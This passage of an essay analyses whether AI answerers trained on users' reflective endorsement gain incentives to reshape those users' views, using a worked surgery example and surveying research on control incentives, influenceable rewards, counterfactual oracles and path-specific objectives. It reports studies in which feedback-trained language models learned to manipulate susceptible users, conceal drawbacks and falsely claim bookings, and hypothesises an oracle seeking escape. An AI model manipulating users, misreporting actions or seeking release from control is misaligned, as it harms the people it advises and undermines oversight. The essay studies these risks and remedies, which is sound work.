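The missing labels give developers a practical reason to prefer a modest version of the informed asker. They can check predictions about patients who spend a week with the surgical records and talk to two former patients, but not predictions about an Ana who knows everything. Suppose they follow 200 patients for whom the model predicted a 69% chance of choosing surgery, and 138 choose it. The prediction was then accurate for the group, but Ana still can't learn from it whether she would choose surgery herself.

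## Does aiming at reflective endorsement give the answerer goals over the asker's views?

Suppose developers have a model that predicts considered verdicts well enough, and they train the answerer to score highly on the model's predictions. The answerer can then raise its score by giving Ana a better answer. If the answer can change the person who gives the verdict, the answerer may also be able to raise its score by changing that person. Whether this works depends on whose verdict the developers use and what that person has read before giving it.

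### Three versions of the score

"What Ana would accept on reflection" can mean at least three things, and each connects the answer to the score by a different causal path.

- *Version 1: realised endorsement.* Developers ask the actual Ana a year later whether she accepts the answer. The path runs from the answer to her beliefs and wishes, from there to her verdict, and from her verdict to the score. An answer that changes Ana changes its own judge.
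- *Version 2: exposed endorsement.* A model predicts what Ana would say if she read the answer and then reflected for a week. The path runs through an imagined reader instead of the actual one, but the answer still affects how she reflects.
- *Version 3: hypothetical endorsement.* The model starts from Ana as she was before she got any answer. It predicts what she would conclude after a week with the records, and scores each candidate answer against that conclusion. No path leads from the answer to the judge.

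Christiano acknowledged the problem with exposed endorsement in his Arbital post about the function V. He wrote that if people rate an AI's proposed actions, the AI will optimise those actions so that "merely viewing them will distort the human's judgment". He added that some safety researchers consider this a fatal objection.

An example with invented numbers shows how the versions can disagree. Suppose the answerer is choosing between two replies to Ana. The balanced reply gives the 60% chance of relief and the 40% chance of lasting damage, explains the break-even point, and leaves the decision to her. The one-sided reply mentions the damage but not the chance of relief, and adds that people with back pain tend to be happier once they stop hoping for a cure. Suppose this is true, so neither reply contains a false sentence.

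The balanced reply leaves Ana's hopes as they were. There is a 70% chance that she accepts that reply a year later, because she may regret whichever choice she made. The one-sided reply has an 80% chance of persuading her to give up on walking without pain. If it persuades her, there is a 95% chance that she accepts it a year later. If it fails, she resents it, and the chance that she accepts it is only 20%. Its realised endorsement is therefore 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.80.

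Under exposed endorsement, the imagined Ana reads the records after reading the reply, so the one-sided reply still persuades her at the end of the week only half the time. She accepts it with 95% probability if it still persuades her and 10% if it doesn't, which gives 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.525. Under hypothetical endorsement, nothing has persuaded her beforehand, so the probability is 10%.

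| Reply | Realised | Exposed | Hypothetical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One-sided | 0.80 | 0.525 | 0.10 |

Judging by the endorsement Ana actually gives favours the one-sided reply, even though she would favour the balanced one if she were informed. Waiting a year doesn't correct the mistake, because if she never has the operation, she never finds out what it would have done for her.

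Exposed endorsement favours the balanced reply here, but only because the one-sided reply's persuasion often wears off. If the persuasion lasts the week with probability *q*, the one-sided reply scores 0.95*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*), which exceeds the balanced reply's 0.90 once *q* is above about 0.94. An answerer that can search through millions of replies might find wording that persuasive, though a clumsy one won't. The actual Ana would then read the same words without a week of medical records to counteract them.

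### When a path becomes an incentive

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a formal test for whether a system has a reason to control something. They draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. It contains a decision *D*, a utility *U* that the system maximises, and other variables such as *X*. For Ana, *D* is the choice of reply, *U* is the score, and *X* might be what she hopes for. There is an *instrumental control incentive* on *X* if, for every optimal policy π\* and some possible decision *d*,

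*E_π\*[U_(X_d)] ≠ E_π\*[U]*

where both averages take into account what the system knows when it decides. The left-hand side is the expected score if the system makes its usual decision but *X* takes the value it would have had under *d*. In other words, the test asks whether the system's effect on *X*, taken separately from everything else it does, makes a difference to the score.

Under realised endorsement, the one-sided reply is best, with a score of 0.80. If the answerer gave that reply but Ana kept the hopes that the balanced reply would have left her with, the score would fall to 0.20, so the answerer has a control incentive on her hopes. Under hypothetical endorsement, the best reply scores 0.90 whatever happens to the actual Ana's hopes, so the answerer has no such incentive.

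Everitt and colleagues also prove that such an incentive is possible if and only if the diagram has a directed path from the decision through *X* to the utility. Developers can therefore use the diagram to look for these incentives before they know any of the numbers. But the diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and missing or incorrect arrows can make the conclusion wrong.

Their main example is a system that recommends posts to maximise clicks. Posts can affect a user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the system might favour posts that make people emotional and therefore easier to predict. They suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, which closely resembles hypothetical endorsement. This remedy works only if the model predicts the clicks of the original user, not of a user already influenced by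 earlier posts, so they suggest training it on posts offered one at a time. A model of Ana's verdicts would need similar care, because if its training data came from people who had already received a dozen persuasive answers, it would predict the views of persuaded people.

An answerer can have an incentive to change the asker's views without having that as a goal. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intention, which concerns why a system chose its policy, from a control incentive, which concerns whether an optimal policy would benefit from controlling a variable. An answerer trained on realised endorsement might never discover that lowering Ana's hopes increases endorsement. However, on that paper's definition, a system can intentionally bring about an outcome only if a path runs through the outcome to the system's utility, so removing the path rules out both the intention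 and the incentive.

### Which Ana should count?

Even without a persuasive answerer, Ana's preferences will change, and developers have to decide which preferences the AI should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual mathematical model of an AI's task to allow for this. Instead of scoring every action with a single reward function, the extended model gives a person a "cognitive state" θ, which includes her beliefs, emotions and preferences, and each θ has its own reward function. The same action may therefore score well under one state and badly under another, and the AI's actions can change which state she is in.

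In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first exposure scores −100 by his preferences at the time, and each later one scores +100. The total is 0 after two steps and +100 after three, so an AI that adds up Bob's ratings as they come in will convert him if it looks at least three steps ahead. An AI that counts only his final verdict will convert him even if it looks just one step ahead.

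Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI might have in such cases.

| Objective | Whose preferences score the AI's actions | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | It can pay to make her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Her early views may become locked in |
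| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have developed without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI may not alter their course | Little may be left for the AI to do |
| Myopic reward | The person's at each moment, looking one step ahead | Some influence pays immediately |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose it |
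| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have, all of which must favour the AI over inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

Realised endorsement is close to final reward. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary training on human ratings is also close to final reward, because raters judge a reply after reading it. They class Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition as a privileged reward, and hypothetical endorsement belongs in the same class.

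Using a fixed judge, such as the person's original preferences, doesn't guarantee that the AI will leave their views alone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek has a great ambition to be a poet, but if his AI assistant encourages him, he will become one and hate it. An assistant that maximises the original Derek's preferences will encourage him anyway, and keep encouraging him after he has changed his mind. His change of mind doesn't help the assistant satisfy those preferences, but it happens because people come to dislike the life he wanted once they live it.

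Carroll and colleagues would still find an incentive for influence here. On their definition, an objective creates one if every optimal policy makes the person's cognitive state develop differently than it would have if the AI had done nothing. This is much broader than the test that Everitt and colleagues use, which ignores side effects. If Ana thinks recovery takes a week, every good answer will change her belief, so the broader definition counts even honest teaching as influence. The narrower one counts it only if the score depends on what she ends up believing. Developers need both, because the narrower test can miss harmful side effects and the broader one doesn't distinguish teaching from manipulation.

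Carroll and colleagues did not find an objective that avoids every problem either. ParetoUD allows influence only when a person would approve of it under every set of preferences they might come to have. This is much like requiring that the asker endorse an answer under every acceptable way of reflecting. In Bob's case, it permits only inaction. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept an AI that often does nothing or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable.

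### What models learn from feedback

These arguments concern optimal systems, and a real system might never find the manipulation that would benefit it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), starting with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, and the team retrained it on the conversations that received especially good or bad feedback. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

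In one setting, users described a temptation such as taking drugs, and some of them gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged it. The model learned to encourage those users, even when they were only 2% of the total, and behaved well with the other 98%. It identified these users from descriptions of their character, such as being gullible or dependent on the chatbot. On public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, a model trained with so few susceptible users looked no worse than the original.

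This shows that a model can find people whose approval is easy to win, but not that it can make them that way. Another setting comes closer to showing that. Its users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying smoking for the first time, and the simulation gave those who did it a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. After training, the chatbot left out the drawbacks and many more users went ahead. As in realised endorsement, the advice changed what people did and felt, and the changed people then rated the advice. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic for every user to enjoy the harmful choice, but their 2% result suggests that a model might learn to pick out the few who would.

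Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training material. Using another model to remove harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In a third setting, the chatbot had learned to claim it had booked a ticket when the booking system had failed. Removing those lies from the training material taught it to talk customers out of travelling instead, which is less obviously wrong and harder to detect.

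When the team let a trained model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. That reasoning may not reflect how the model chose its reply. Still, the result suggests that developers shouldn't rely on an answerer's own account of what Ana would endorse on reflection, since training can distort that account as well as the answers.

No real people took part, and most of the training looked only one or two turns ahead. The team tried up to ten turns, but training became unstable and the models did not become noticeably more harmful. So the study is stronger evidence for worries about short-term influence than for worries about an answerer that spends months remaking someone's values.

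Results with real feedback have been milder so far. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot to earn the "Love" reactions that users attach to messages. Users had often reacted this way to affectionate goodbyes, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% under the most aggressive training. That version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly. It had learned to imitate what users already loved, without changing their preferences.

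*Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a study that trained models to win over simulated audiences, warns that such models may gradually shape the preferences people use to judge them. It also notes that real audiences can draw on outside knowledge and punish invented claims, which might reduce the problem.

*CogManip* (2026) gave models explicit goals, such as steering the user towards one option or making her more dependent. With these goals, DeepSeek-V3.2 relied more on emotional tactics that weaken a person's resistance. The results also suggest that stronger alignment training can stop such a goal from turning into effective pressure. They show what a model may do once it has a goal over the asker, but leave open whether training on her verdicts would create one.

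### When the informed asker has plans for the actual one

Using hypothetical endorsement as the standard removes the answerer's reason to tamper with the judge. It may still give the answerer goals for the actual Ana's views, depending on what the informed Ana is judging.

Asking the informed Ana what to tell her actual self fixed the problem with questions such as "What am I failing to understand?" But an adviser also considers how her advice will affect the person who receives it. Suppose the informed Ana thinks that her actual self has always relied too much on her sister's opinions and would be better off thinking for herself. Ana asks only how long recovery takes. "Four months" is correct, but the informed Ana might give a higher rating to "four months, and remember that your sister has been wrong about your health before". An answerer that maximises this rating would then be trying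 to weaken her sister's influence on her, an aim that Ana never mentioned.

In the diagram, a new path runs from the answer to the actual Ana's development, then to the informed Ana's verdict, and then to the score. Although the answer can't change the informed Ana, it can affect her verdict by changing the development she judges. By the path criterion, a control incentive on Ana's development is possible again.

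This can be benign. Good doctors hope that their patients will become less afraid, and Ana might be grateful for the remark about her sister, though she might also be furious. She can ask a doctor what he is hoping for and tell him to stop, but here the hopes are those of the informed Ana, whom she has never met and can't argue with. The answerer will hold back only as much as the informed Ana thinks it should. It will avoid working on Ana's character without her knowledge if the informed Ana strongly dislikes the idea of anyone doing that, but it will push Ana if the informed Ana thinks she needs it.

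Even if developers ask the informed Ana only whether an answer is correct, so that its effects don't count, scoring for accuracy can give the answerer goals over her views. Yudkowsky made this argument in his 2012 *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, had suggested building AI that works like Google Maps, displaying information for people to use as they wish. Yudkowsky replied that "describe the consequences of an action to the user" sounds harmless only because it is in English. A mathematical version would be more like "increase the correspondence between the user's belief about relevant consequences and reality". A system with that aim has to model the user, predict how each possible explanation would change her beliefs, and choose an explanation on that basis.

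You can make a belief match reality by changing either the belief or reality. Yudkowsky borrowed an example of the second from a commenter called Viliam_Bur. A patient asks an AI for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The AI tells him that there isn't one, that he will certainly die soon, and that its report is almost perfectly reliable. In despair, he ends his life, which makes the prediction true and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

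The same thing can happen with less drastic answers. Suppose physiotherapy has a 60% chance of curing Ana's pain if she keeps it up. The answerer states a probability that she will be cured, and its penalty is the square of the difference between that probability and the result, which is 1 for a cure and 0 for no cure. If it says 60% and Ana keeps up the physiotherapy, its expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If it says 0%, and Ana believes it and gives up, she isn't cured and the penalty is zero. An informed Ana who judged only correctness would have to accept "you won't be cured", even though it came true only because she believed it and gave up.

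An informed Ana who considered the effects would reject that answer immediately. But she would then be judging the answer by its effects on Ana, and judging answers that way is how her plans for Ana became the answerer's goals. Yudkowsky thought other simple targets would fail too. An AI that maximised the goodness of the outcome might tell the user something false because believing it would lead to a good result, and one that maximised happiness would face pressure to talk people into taking drugs. He claimed only that harmless-sounding descriptions of an oracle hide choices like these, not that any particular failure was certain.

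Most answers don't become true because the asker believes them. Ana's belief about the recovery time, for example, won't change it. For questions like hers, judging answers by whether they are correct does remove the answerer's goal over the asker's views. But correctness doesn't determine which of many correct answers to give, and the balanced and one-sided replies to Ana were both correct.

### One question after another

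So far Ana has asked a single question, but people now consult the same AI for months. Even if an informed Ana who hasn't seen the answer judges each one, she starts from the views Ana held when she asked the question, including any changes that earlier answers made to them.

Suppose that she scores lasting damage at −3, and that each answer about other people's experience of numbness moves her score 0.3 towards zero. After five answers she is at −1.5, the break-even point. After six she is at −1.2, and the operation's expected score is 0.6 − 0.48 = 0.12. None of the answers recommended surgery, and her informed self may have approved of each one, but together they have reversed the advice. The scores would be the same whether she had learned what numbness is like or had got used to the idea because it kept coming up.

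Two recent experiments suggest that such shifts are possible, but their results differ on how long the shifts last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), short conversations with a persuasive chatbot moved people's moral judgements in the direction the researchers had chosen, and the change persisted. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a conversation of at most ten minutes moved people's stated priorities towards personal concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the study's scale, compared with people who saw AI material without interacting. That shift was temporary, but it could still affect a decision made while it lasts, and people often consult an AI when they are making a decision.

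The first of these chatbots was built to persuade, so its effects may be larger than those of an ordinary answerer. In ordinary use, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a risk of distorting someone's beliefs usually became riskier as they went on, while the risk mostly stayed the same in those where people handed over value judgements. They found no confirmed case of a user whose value judgements had been distorted. However, their method could detect one only if the user recognised the harm and said so in the same conversation, and someone whose values have shifted may not notice. They think repeated small distortions can compound, because people end up in situations that reflect the distortions instead of what they care about.

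An answerer can also fail by relying on preferences Ana no longer has. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 leading models on months of simulated conversation in which a life event changes what the user wants. All of them chose the outdated preference more often than random errors would explain. Better memory didn't solve the problem, because the history recorded the event but never stated the new preference. If Ana had mentioned that her elderly father was moving in, an answerer might still advise her as if she could spend four months recovering. This failure comes from a mistake rather than an incentive, but it can have the same effect as the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe.

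### Scoring each answer separately

Ana's views may drift without the answerer planning it, but an answerer whose score is the total over many questions has a reason to make her easier to please, even if an informed Ana judges each answer. Suppose reply A scores 0.8 and leaves her as she is, so the next reply will also score 0.8. Reply B scores 0.7 but makes her less demanding, so the next reply will score 1.0. The totals are 1.6 and 1.7, so the answerer chooses B. If developers instead score each reply separately and the answerer considers only the current one, it chooses A.

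Christiano's approval-directed agents work in this way, because the agent, Arthur, doesn't choose actions to win better ratings later from Hugh, the person who rates them. In the 2014 post on Arbital, Christiano wrote that Arthur "will make no effort to manipulate these judgments". He also expected such agents to fail gracefully. If Hugh were apathetic and rated actions carelessly, Arthur would do careless work, and people would soon notice. An agent with a badly specified long-term goal, by contrast, would have a reason to hide the mistake.

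Arbital's *Act based agents* adds an argument from robustness. An AI with only a vague idea of what people want can still work out that they wouldn't approve of being killed or manipulated. Christiano compares the right account of human preferences to a target in the middle of a huge crater. An AI that lands anywhere in the crater will do things like ask the user and avoid manipulating her, which will eventually bring it to the centre.

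This is a good reply to the fear that an answerer must end up planning Ana's life, but it has limits. Christiano admits that he can't say exactly what separates these agents from ordinary goal-directed ones. In his example, the user of a chess program may want it to castle, keep its bishop, win the game, earn respect for his research team, or help him live a fulfilling life, and a judge could rate a single move by any of these goals. If the informed Ana rates each answer by what it will do for the rest of her life, the answerer carries out her long-term plans one answer at a time without having to make any of its own.

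Looking only one step ahead also doesn't help if the answer can change the person who judges it. Final reward favoured converting Bob after a single step, and realised endorsement favours the one-sided reply to Ana even if she never asks another question. Carroll and colleagues show that shorter horizons remove some kinds of influence but not others. Shorter horizons can even encourage influence whose drawbacks come later. For example, a system that considers only the next click benefits from clickbait, but it wouldn't if it also counted the clicks it will lose when users stop trusting it.

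Even when each reply is scored separately, its score may also depend on earlier turns. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that its models of user satisfaction gave too much weight to the mood of earlier turns and too little to the quality of the latest reply. An answerer trained on the sum of such scores over a conversation could gain by putting the user in a good mood early on. Developers can also unintentionally reintroduce the total as a target if they compare versions of an answerer by how satisfied people are after six months and keep the best one. That process can favour a version that makes people easier to satisfy, even if no version plans ahead.

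Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, reconsidered Christiano's idea in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's programme for training such agents. Byrnes doesn't think IDA would work for very powerful AI, but he wants to salvage the idea of approval-direction from it. He follows Abram Demski's argument that an AI that maximises a person's future evaluation has a reason to brainwash her. If the person as she is now evaluates the plan, brainwashing gets a low score, because she doesn't want it.

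Byrnes thinks people sometimes work like this. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, and would love his approval. Alex could try to trick Hugh into thinking he is honest, and it might work. But when Alex considers this, he imagines what Hugh would think of the plan, and that puts him off manipulating Hugh.

Byrnes identifies two problems that he hasn't solved. A real person can't inspect the billions of small plans an AI would consider, so the AI needs a learned substitute for that person, which may come to differ from the original. The substitute must also judge ideas that the real person wouldn't understand. Byrnes says he has no complete plan for safe AI based on this approach. A commenter worried that nothing will correct imagined approval if it drifts away from what is actually good. Nobody can talk to the informed Ana the way Alex can talk to Hugh.

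Alex's pride also protects Hugh only from changes that the present Hugh would object to. If Hugh wishes he were less stubborn, an Alex guided by the imagined Hugh might spend years trying to make him less stubborn, while being completely honest with him.

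## Can the answerer's influence on the asker be limited?

Learning that recovery takes four months changes what Ana believes, so an answerer that never influenced her couldn't help her. Developers have to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and make sure the answerer gains nothing from any other kind. Some technical proposals try to remove that gain first, without settling exactly which kinds are acceptable.

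### Scoring answers that nobody reads

An answerer can't raise its score by persuading people if it scores only when nobody reads the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, worked out how such a system could still be useful. They assumed the worst about it: an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that earns its highest reward by escaping, and that could send at least one message that would get somebody to release it. Their *counterfactual oracle* works like this:

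1. The oracle gives an answer *o* to a question about some measurable quantity *F*.
2. Usually, the oracle then shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer afterwards.
3. Occasionally, a random event *E* erases the answer before anyone sees it. An automatic judge waits to find out what *F* is and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The reward is *I_E* × *S(F, o)*, where *I_E* is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. *S* is a scoring rule, such as minus the squared error, whose average is highest when *o* equals the expected value of *F*. The oracle therefore does best by reporting the value it expects *F* to have if nobody reads the answer. It gains nothing by writing a message that persuades a reader to release it, because its reward is zero whenever someone reads the answer.

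This solves the problem with the physiotherapy forecast that came true because Ana believed it. If nobody reads the forecast and she keeps up the physiotherapy, "0%" has an expected penalty of 0.6, compared with 0.24 for "60%".

The drawback is that the oracle describes a world in which it said nothing. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies whose investors react to forecasts. A company's actual profit was 70% of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60% of the published forecast. So a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the published forecast was 6. The network's error fell to zero when nobody read its forecasts, but not when people did. This wouldn't matter for Ana's recovery time, which doesn't depend on what she believes. It would matter for physiotherapy if reading "60%" made her more determined to keep going.

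Reflective endorsement is much harder to score this way, because Ana can't endorse an answer she hasn't read. Developers could instead ask the oracle for the probability that she will favour surgery after a week with the records. If the answer was erased, she would spend the week with the records, reach her own conclusion and report it to the automatic judge. The oracle would have no reason to influence her, and it would be scored against her actual verdict instead of a model's prediction. But if one answer in a hundred is erased, a hundred of every 10,000 askers would each have to spend a week reflecting and would get no answer.

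The method also can't choose between two explanations of the same facts, because someone has to read an explanation to judge it, and that reader can be persuaded by it. A language model could do the reading, but Armstrong and O'Rourke's guarantee holds only if nothing the oracle writes can manipulate the automatic judge. AI judges have a poor record of resisting manipulation. In Kenton and colleagues' training study, a critic won almost every debate before an AI judge just by writing more.

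Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against putting the same question to another oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle would then forecast a world in which people had read the second one's answer. In practice, if Ana's answer disappeared, she would soon ask another chatbot, and her verdict a week later would depend partly on that chatbot's answer.

They also describe a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which can only pick from a list of replies that people have already judged safe. If the list included the balanced reply to Ana but not the one-sided one, that would solve the problem in her case, but the list would also exclude any true and useful reply that nobody had thought of. Because people do read the reply it picks, this oracle can still gain by choosing a forecast that comes true once Ana believes it.

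### A target the answerer can't move

Many systems learn what a person wants while they are already trying to provide it, so they can influence what they learn. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Banking is easier to succeed in, so a child who aims to be a banker can score 10, while one who aims to be a doctor can score only 1. How far the child can influence the recommendation to get a higher score depends on what the parents would say.

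- If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a goal by choosing whom to ask. The learning process is *riggable*.
- If each parent's answer is an independent coin flip, the chances are even whoever the child asks. The process is *unriggable*, although the choice of parent can still change which goal the child ends up with.
- If the parents are certain to agree, asking either of them only reveals something already settled. The process is *uninfluenceable*.

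More exactly, let *h* be everything the system has done and observed, and *e(h)* the average of the reward functions it might have learned, weighted by their probabilities. A process is unriggable if the expected value of *e(h)* is the same for every policy the system could follow. It is uninfluenceable if the right reward function *R* depends only on what the world is like, μ, so that

*P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)*

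Nothing the system does can then change the target. Its observations are only evidence about μ.

Being unriggable isn't enough. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white victory is one half either way, so the process is unriggable, but the program still gains by swapping because losing on purpose is far easier than winning.

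Armstrong and colleagues trained simple agents on a small grid with two parents, some money and a stethoscope. The money was worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and each step took 0.1 off the score. An ordinary learner took its goal from the first parent it asked. Another agent's target was fixed as whatever the mother would say. The table gives each agent's score measured against that fixed target.

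| What the parents would say | Ordinary learner | Learner with a fixed target |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walks to the mother to hear "banker", then gets the money: 9.5 | Goes straight to the money: 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and goes to the money: −0.1 | Goes straight to the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| Each answers at random | Asks the father, who is nearer: 2.45 | Asks the mother: 5.0 |

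The behaviour in the middle row is the most worrying. The agent has enough information to work out that both parents would say "doctor". But until it asks, its learning rule assigns the two careers equal probability, which makes the money worth 4.9 to it. It avoids asking because that would lower its score.

An answerer that learned Ana's values by asking her could do something similar. She might score lasting damage at −3 on a calm morning but at −1 on a bad night, when she is desperate for relief. The best available advice scores 0 with the first number and 0.2 with the second, so an answerer that adopts whatever number she gives will score higher if it waits for a bad night to ask.

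Armstrong and colleagues show that any learning process can be repaired with a counterfactual. If an agent is told to maximise the reward that someone *will* write in an envelope in an hour, it can write the reward itself. If the instruction instead refers to what someone *would have written* if nobody had switched the agent on, tampering with the envelope achieves nothing. For Ana, the target might be the number she would have given on the morning she asked her question if the answerer had told her nothing. Hypothetical endorsement is also a counterfactual target.

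The drawback is that Ana can't easily correct the answerer. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so to prevent rigging, developers have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" her. If Ana later says that the answerer has misunderstood her fears, it can treat this as evidence about what she would have said that morning. But if she has since met several people who live happily with a numb foot, and cares less about numbness as a result, it will still follow what she would have said that morning. The researchers leave open whether some compromise could be almost unriggable and still easy to modify.

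### Ignoring effects that pass through the asker

Developers may want to keep using Ana's actual reaction and remove only the answerer's reason to change her. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a way to do this. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what we want it to be like and easy to do harm by deliberately interfering with it. People's preferences and political beliefs are examples. Under their proposal, the system gets credit for the effects of its actions except those that pass through the delicate part.

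To calculate this, developers pick a default action, then estimate how well each action would turn out if the delicate part developed as it would have under the default. If Ana's hopes are the delicate part and the balanced reply is the default, the one-sided reply gets no credit for lowering her hopes. Its realised endorsement then counts as only 0.20, and the balanced reply scores higher, at 0.70.

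In one of their simulations, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1. The short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes. An agent with a path-specific objective imagines the person still standing there, sees nothing to gain from pushing, and takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way. It has not become indifferent to where people are, and it adapts to changes that it had no reason to cause. (One might hope for an agent that helped them out of the river, but the objective doesn't cover that.)

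The calculation needs an estimate of how Ana would react if she read the one-sided reply and kept her hopes anyway, and nobody can observe that reaction. The closest observable case is a patient who reads the reply and isn't persuaded, but such patients may have been more stubborn to begin with. Farquhar and colleagues note that when effects unfold over several steps, experiments alone can't identify the quantities involved, so developers must rely on a simulation or further assumptions.

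It is also unclear whether to treat only Ana's values as delicate, or her beliefs too. If her beliefs are included, the answerer gets no credit for telling her that recovery takes four months, because the credit is calculated as if she still believed it takes a week. If only her values are included, the answerer may still gain by misleading her about the facts. An honest account of living with a numb foot corrects her beliefs about numbness and may also change her values, by changing how much she minds it.

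A system can still influence people after its incentive to do so is removed. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which people became more interested in whatever they saw. The path-specific versions slowed the drift in users' tastes with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but they didn't stop it, and even random recommendations changed tastes somewhat. The method makes a system safe only where the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that accidental influence is unlikely to do harm, and nobody knows how to prove stability in general.

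Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences might be fairly stable, because people face pressure from many sides and can think critically about it. That is less reassuring for someone who asks one AI most of her questions. The answers that moved Ana's score for damage from −3 to −1.2 would have moved it just as far if the answerer had gained nothing from the change.

### Limits on how far a person may move

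If some influence remains whatever the incentives, developers need a standard for judging it. In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran start from the view that AI systems can't avoid shaping what people want. They would have a system promote its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only in ways that satisfy five constraints.

- *Reflective endorsement.* Looking back from her final preferences, the person must not be too dissatisfied with the course of events.
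- *Inner coherence.* The system must not create too much conflict between her immediate wants, her goals, her sense of who she is and her values.
- *Bounded influence.* Her preferences must stay within a certain distance of where they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor.
- *Epistemic integrity.* Her factual errors about things that shape her preferences must not be expected to grow.
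- *Empowerment under uncertainty.* The less the system knows about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The endorsement constraint is *D(τ; θ_T) < ε*, where τ is the whole course of events, θ_T is the asker's preferences at the final time *T*, and ε is the tolerance. *D* is high if, at *T*, she would prefer some readily available alternative to τ. Setting a limit in this way is better than maximising her final approval, because the system gains nothing by making her more contented than the limit requires.

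A limit on the chance that Ana later rejects a reply can still favour changing her into someone who is content with it, when honest answers would leave her dissatisfied. If she has a 30% chance of rejecting the balanced reply a year later and a 20% chance of rejecting the one-sided reply, a limit of 25% would forbid the balanced reply and allow the one-sided one.

Inner coherence wouldn't prevent this and might make it worse. Ana wants to walk without pain but fears the operation, and one way to resolve that conflict is to give up on walking. Epistemic integrity does better. Suppose she thinks the chance of relief is 50% when it is actually 60%. If a reply that mentions only the damage lowers her estimate to 30%, her squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.09, so the constraint rules the reply out. But it wouldn't rule out a reply that left her estimate unchanged and made relief seem not worth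 wanting.

Bounded influence would rule out that kind of reply if it changed her enough. It would also limit slow drift. Suppose Ana would have kept scoring damage at −3 without the answerer, each answer moves her score 0.3 towards zero, and her score may end up at most 1 away from what it would have been. The answerer must then stop after three answers, when she has reached −2.1, well short of the break-even point of −1.5. But the limit applies whether she is learning what numbness is like or only getting used to the idea.

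Kanwal and Tran also propose a total budget, which limits the sum of the gaps at every step. A single shift of 0.3 that lasts for twenty conversations uses 6 units, while one that fades after a single conversation uses 0.3. Oddly, this means that a lesson Ana remembers uses far more of the budget than a passing mood.

Kanwal and Tran offer the five constraints as a starting point and do not settle the tolerances, the baselines or how to measure distance between preferences. They also concede that minimal intervention is the wrong baseline for someone whose current course involves addiction or violence. Of the five, keeping options open is probably the easiest to apply to Ana now. If waiting is safe, this constraint favours postponing the operation while the answerer is unsure how she feels about damage.

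### Consent before and after

Another way to stop a system from changing the asker into someone content with its answer is to require her earlier self's approval as well. Suppose a reply must score at least 0.6 with both an informed Ana who hasn't been influenced and the actual Ana a year later. The balanced reply passes, with scores of 0.90 and 0.70 respectively. The one-sided reply fails because it scores only 0.10 with the earlier Ana, despite scoring 0.80 with the later one.

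The asker's later approval matters too. Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life, would approve of his assistant's encouragement now and condemn it later. Requiring both approvals stops the assistant from pushing him into poetry, and also from quietly talking him out of his ambition, since the present Derek would object to that.

Whether the rule forbids real learning depends on what the earlier self has to approve. If she must approve of the *views* she will end up with, the rule forbids far too much, because people who learn something unwelcome often end up with opinions they would have rejected beforehand. While Ana expects to recover in a week, for example, she might be appalled at the thought of turning surgery down, but she may well turn it down once she knows the truth.

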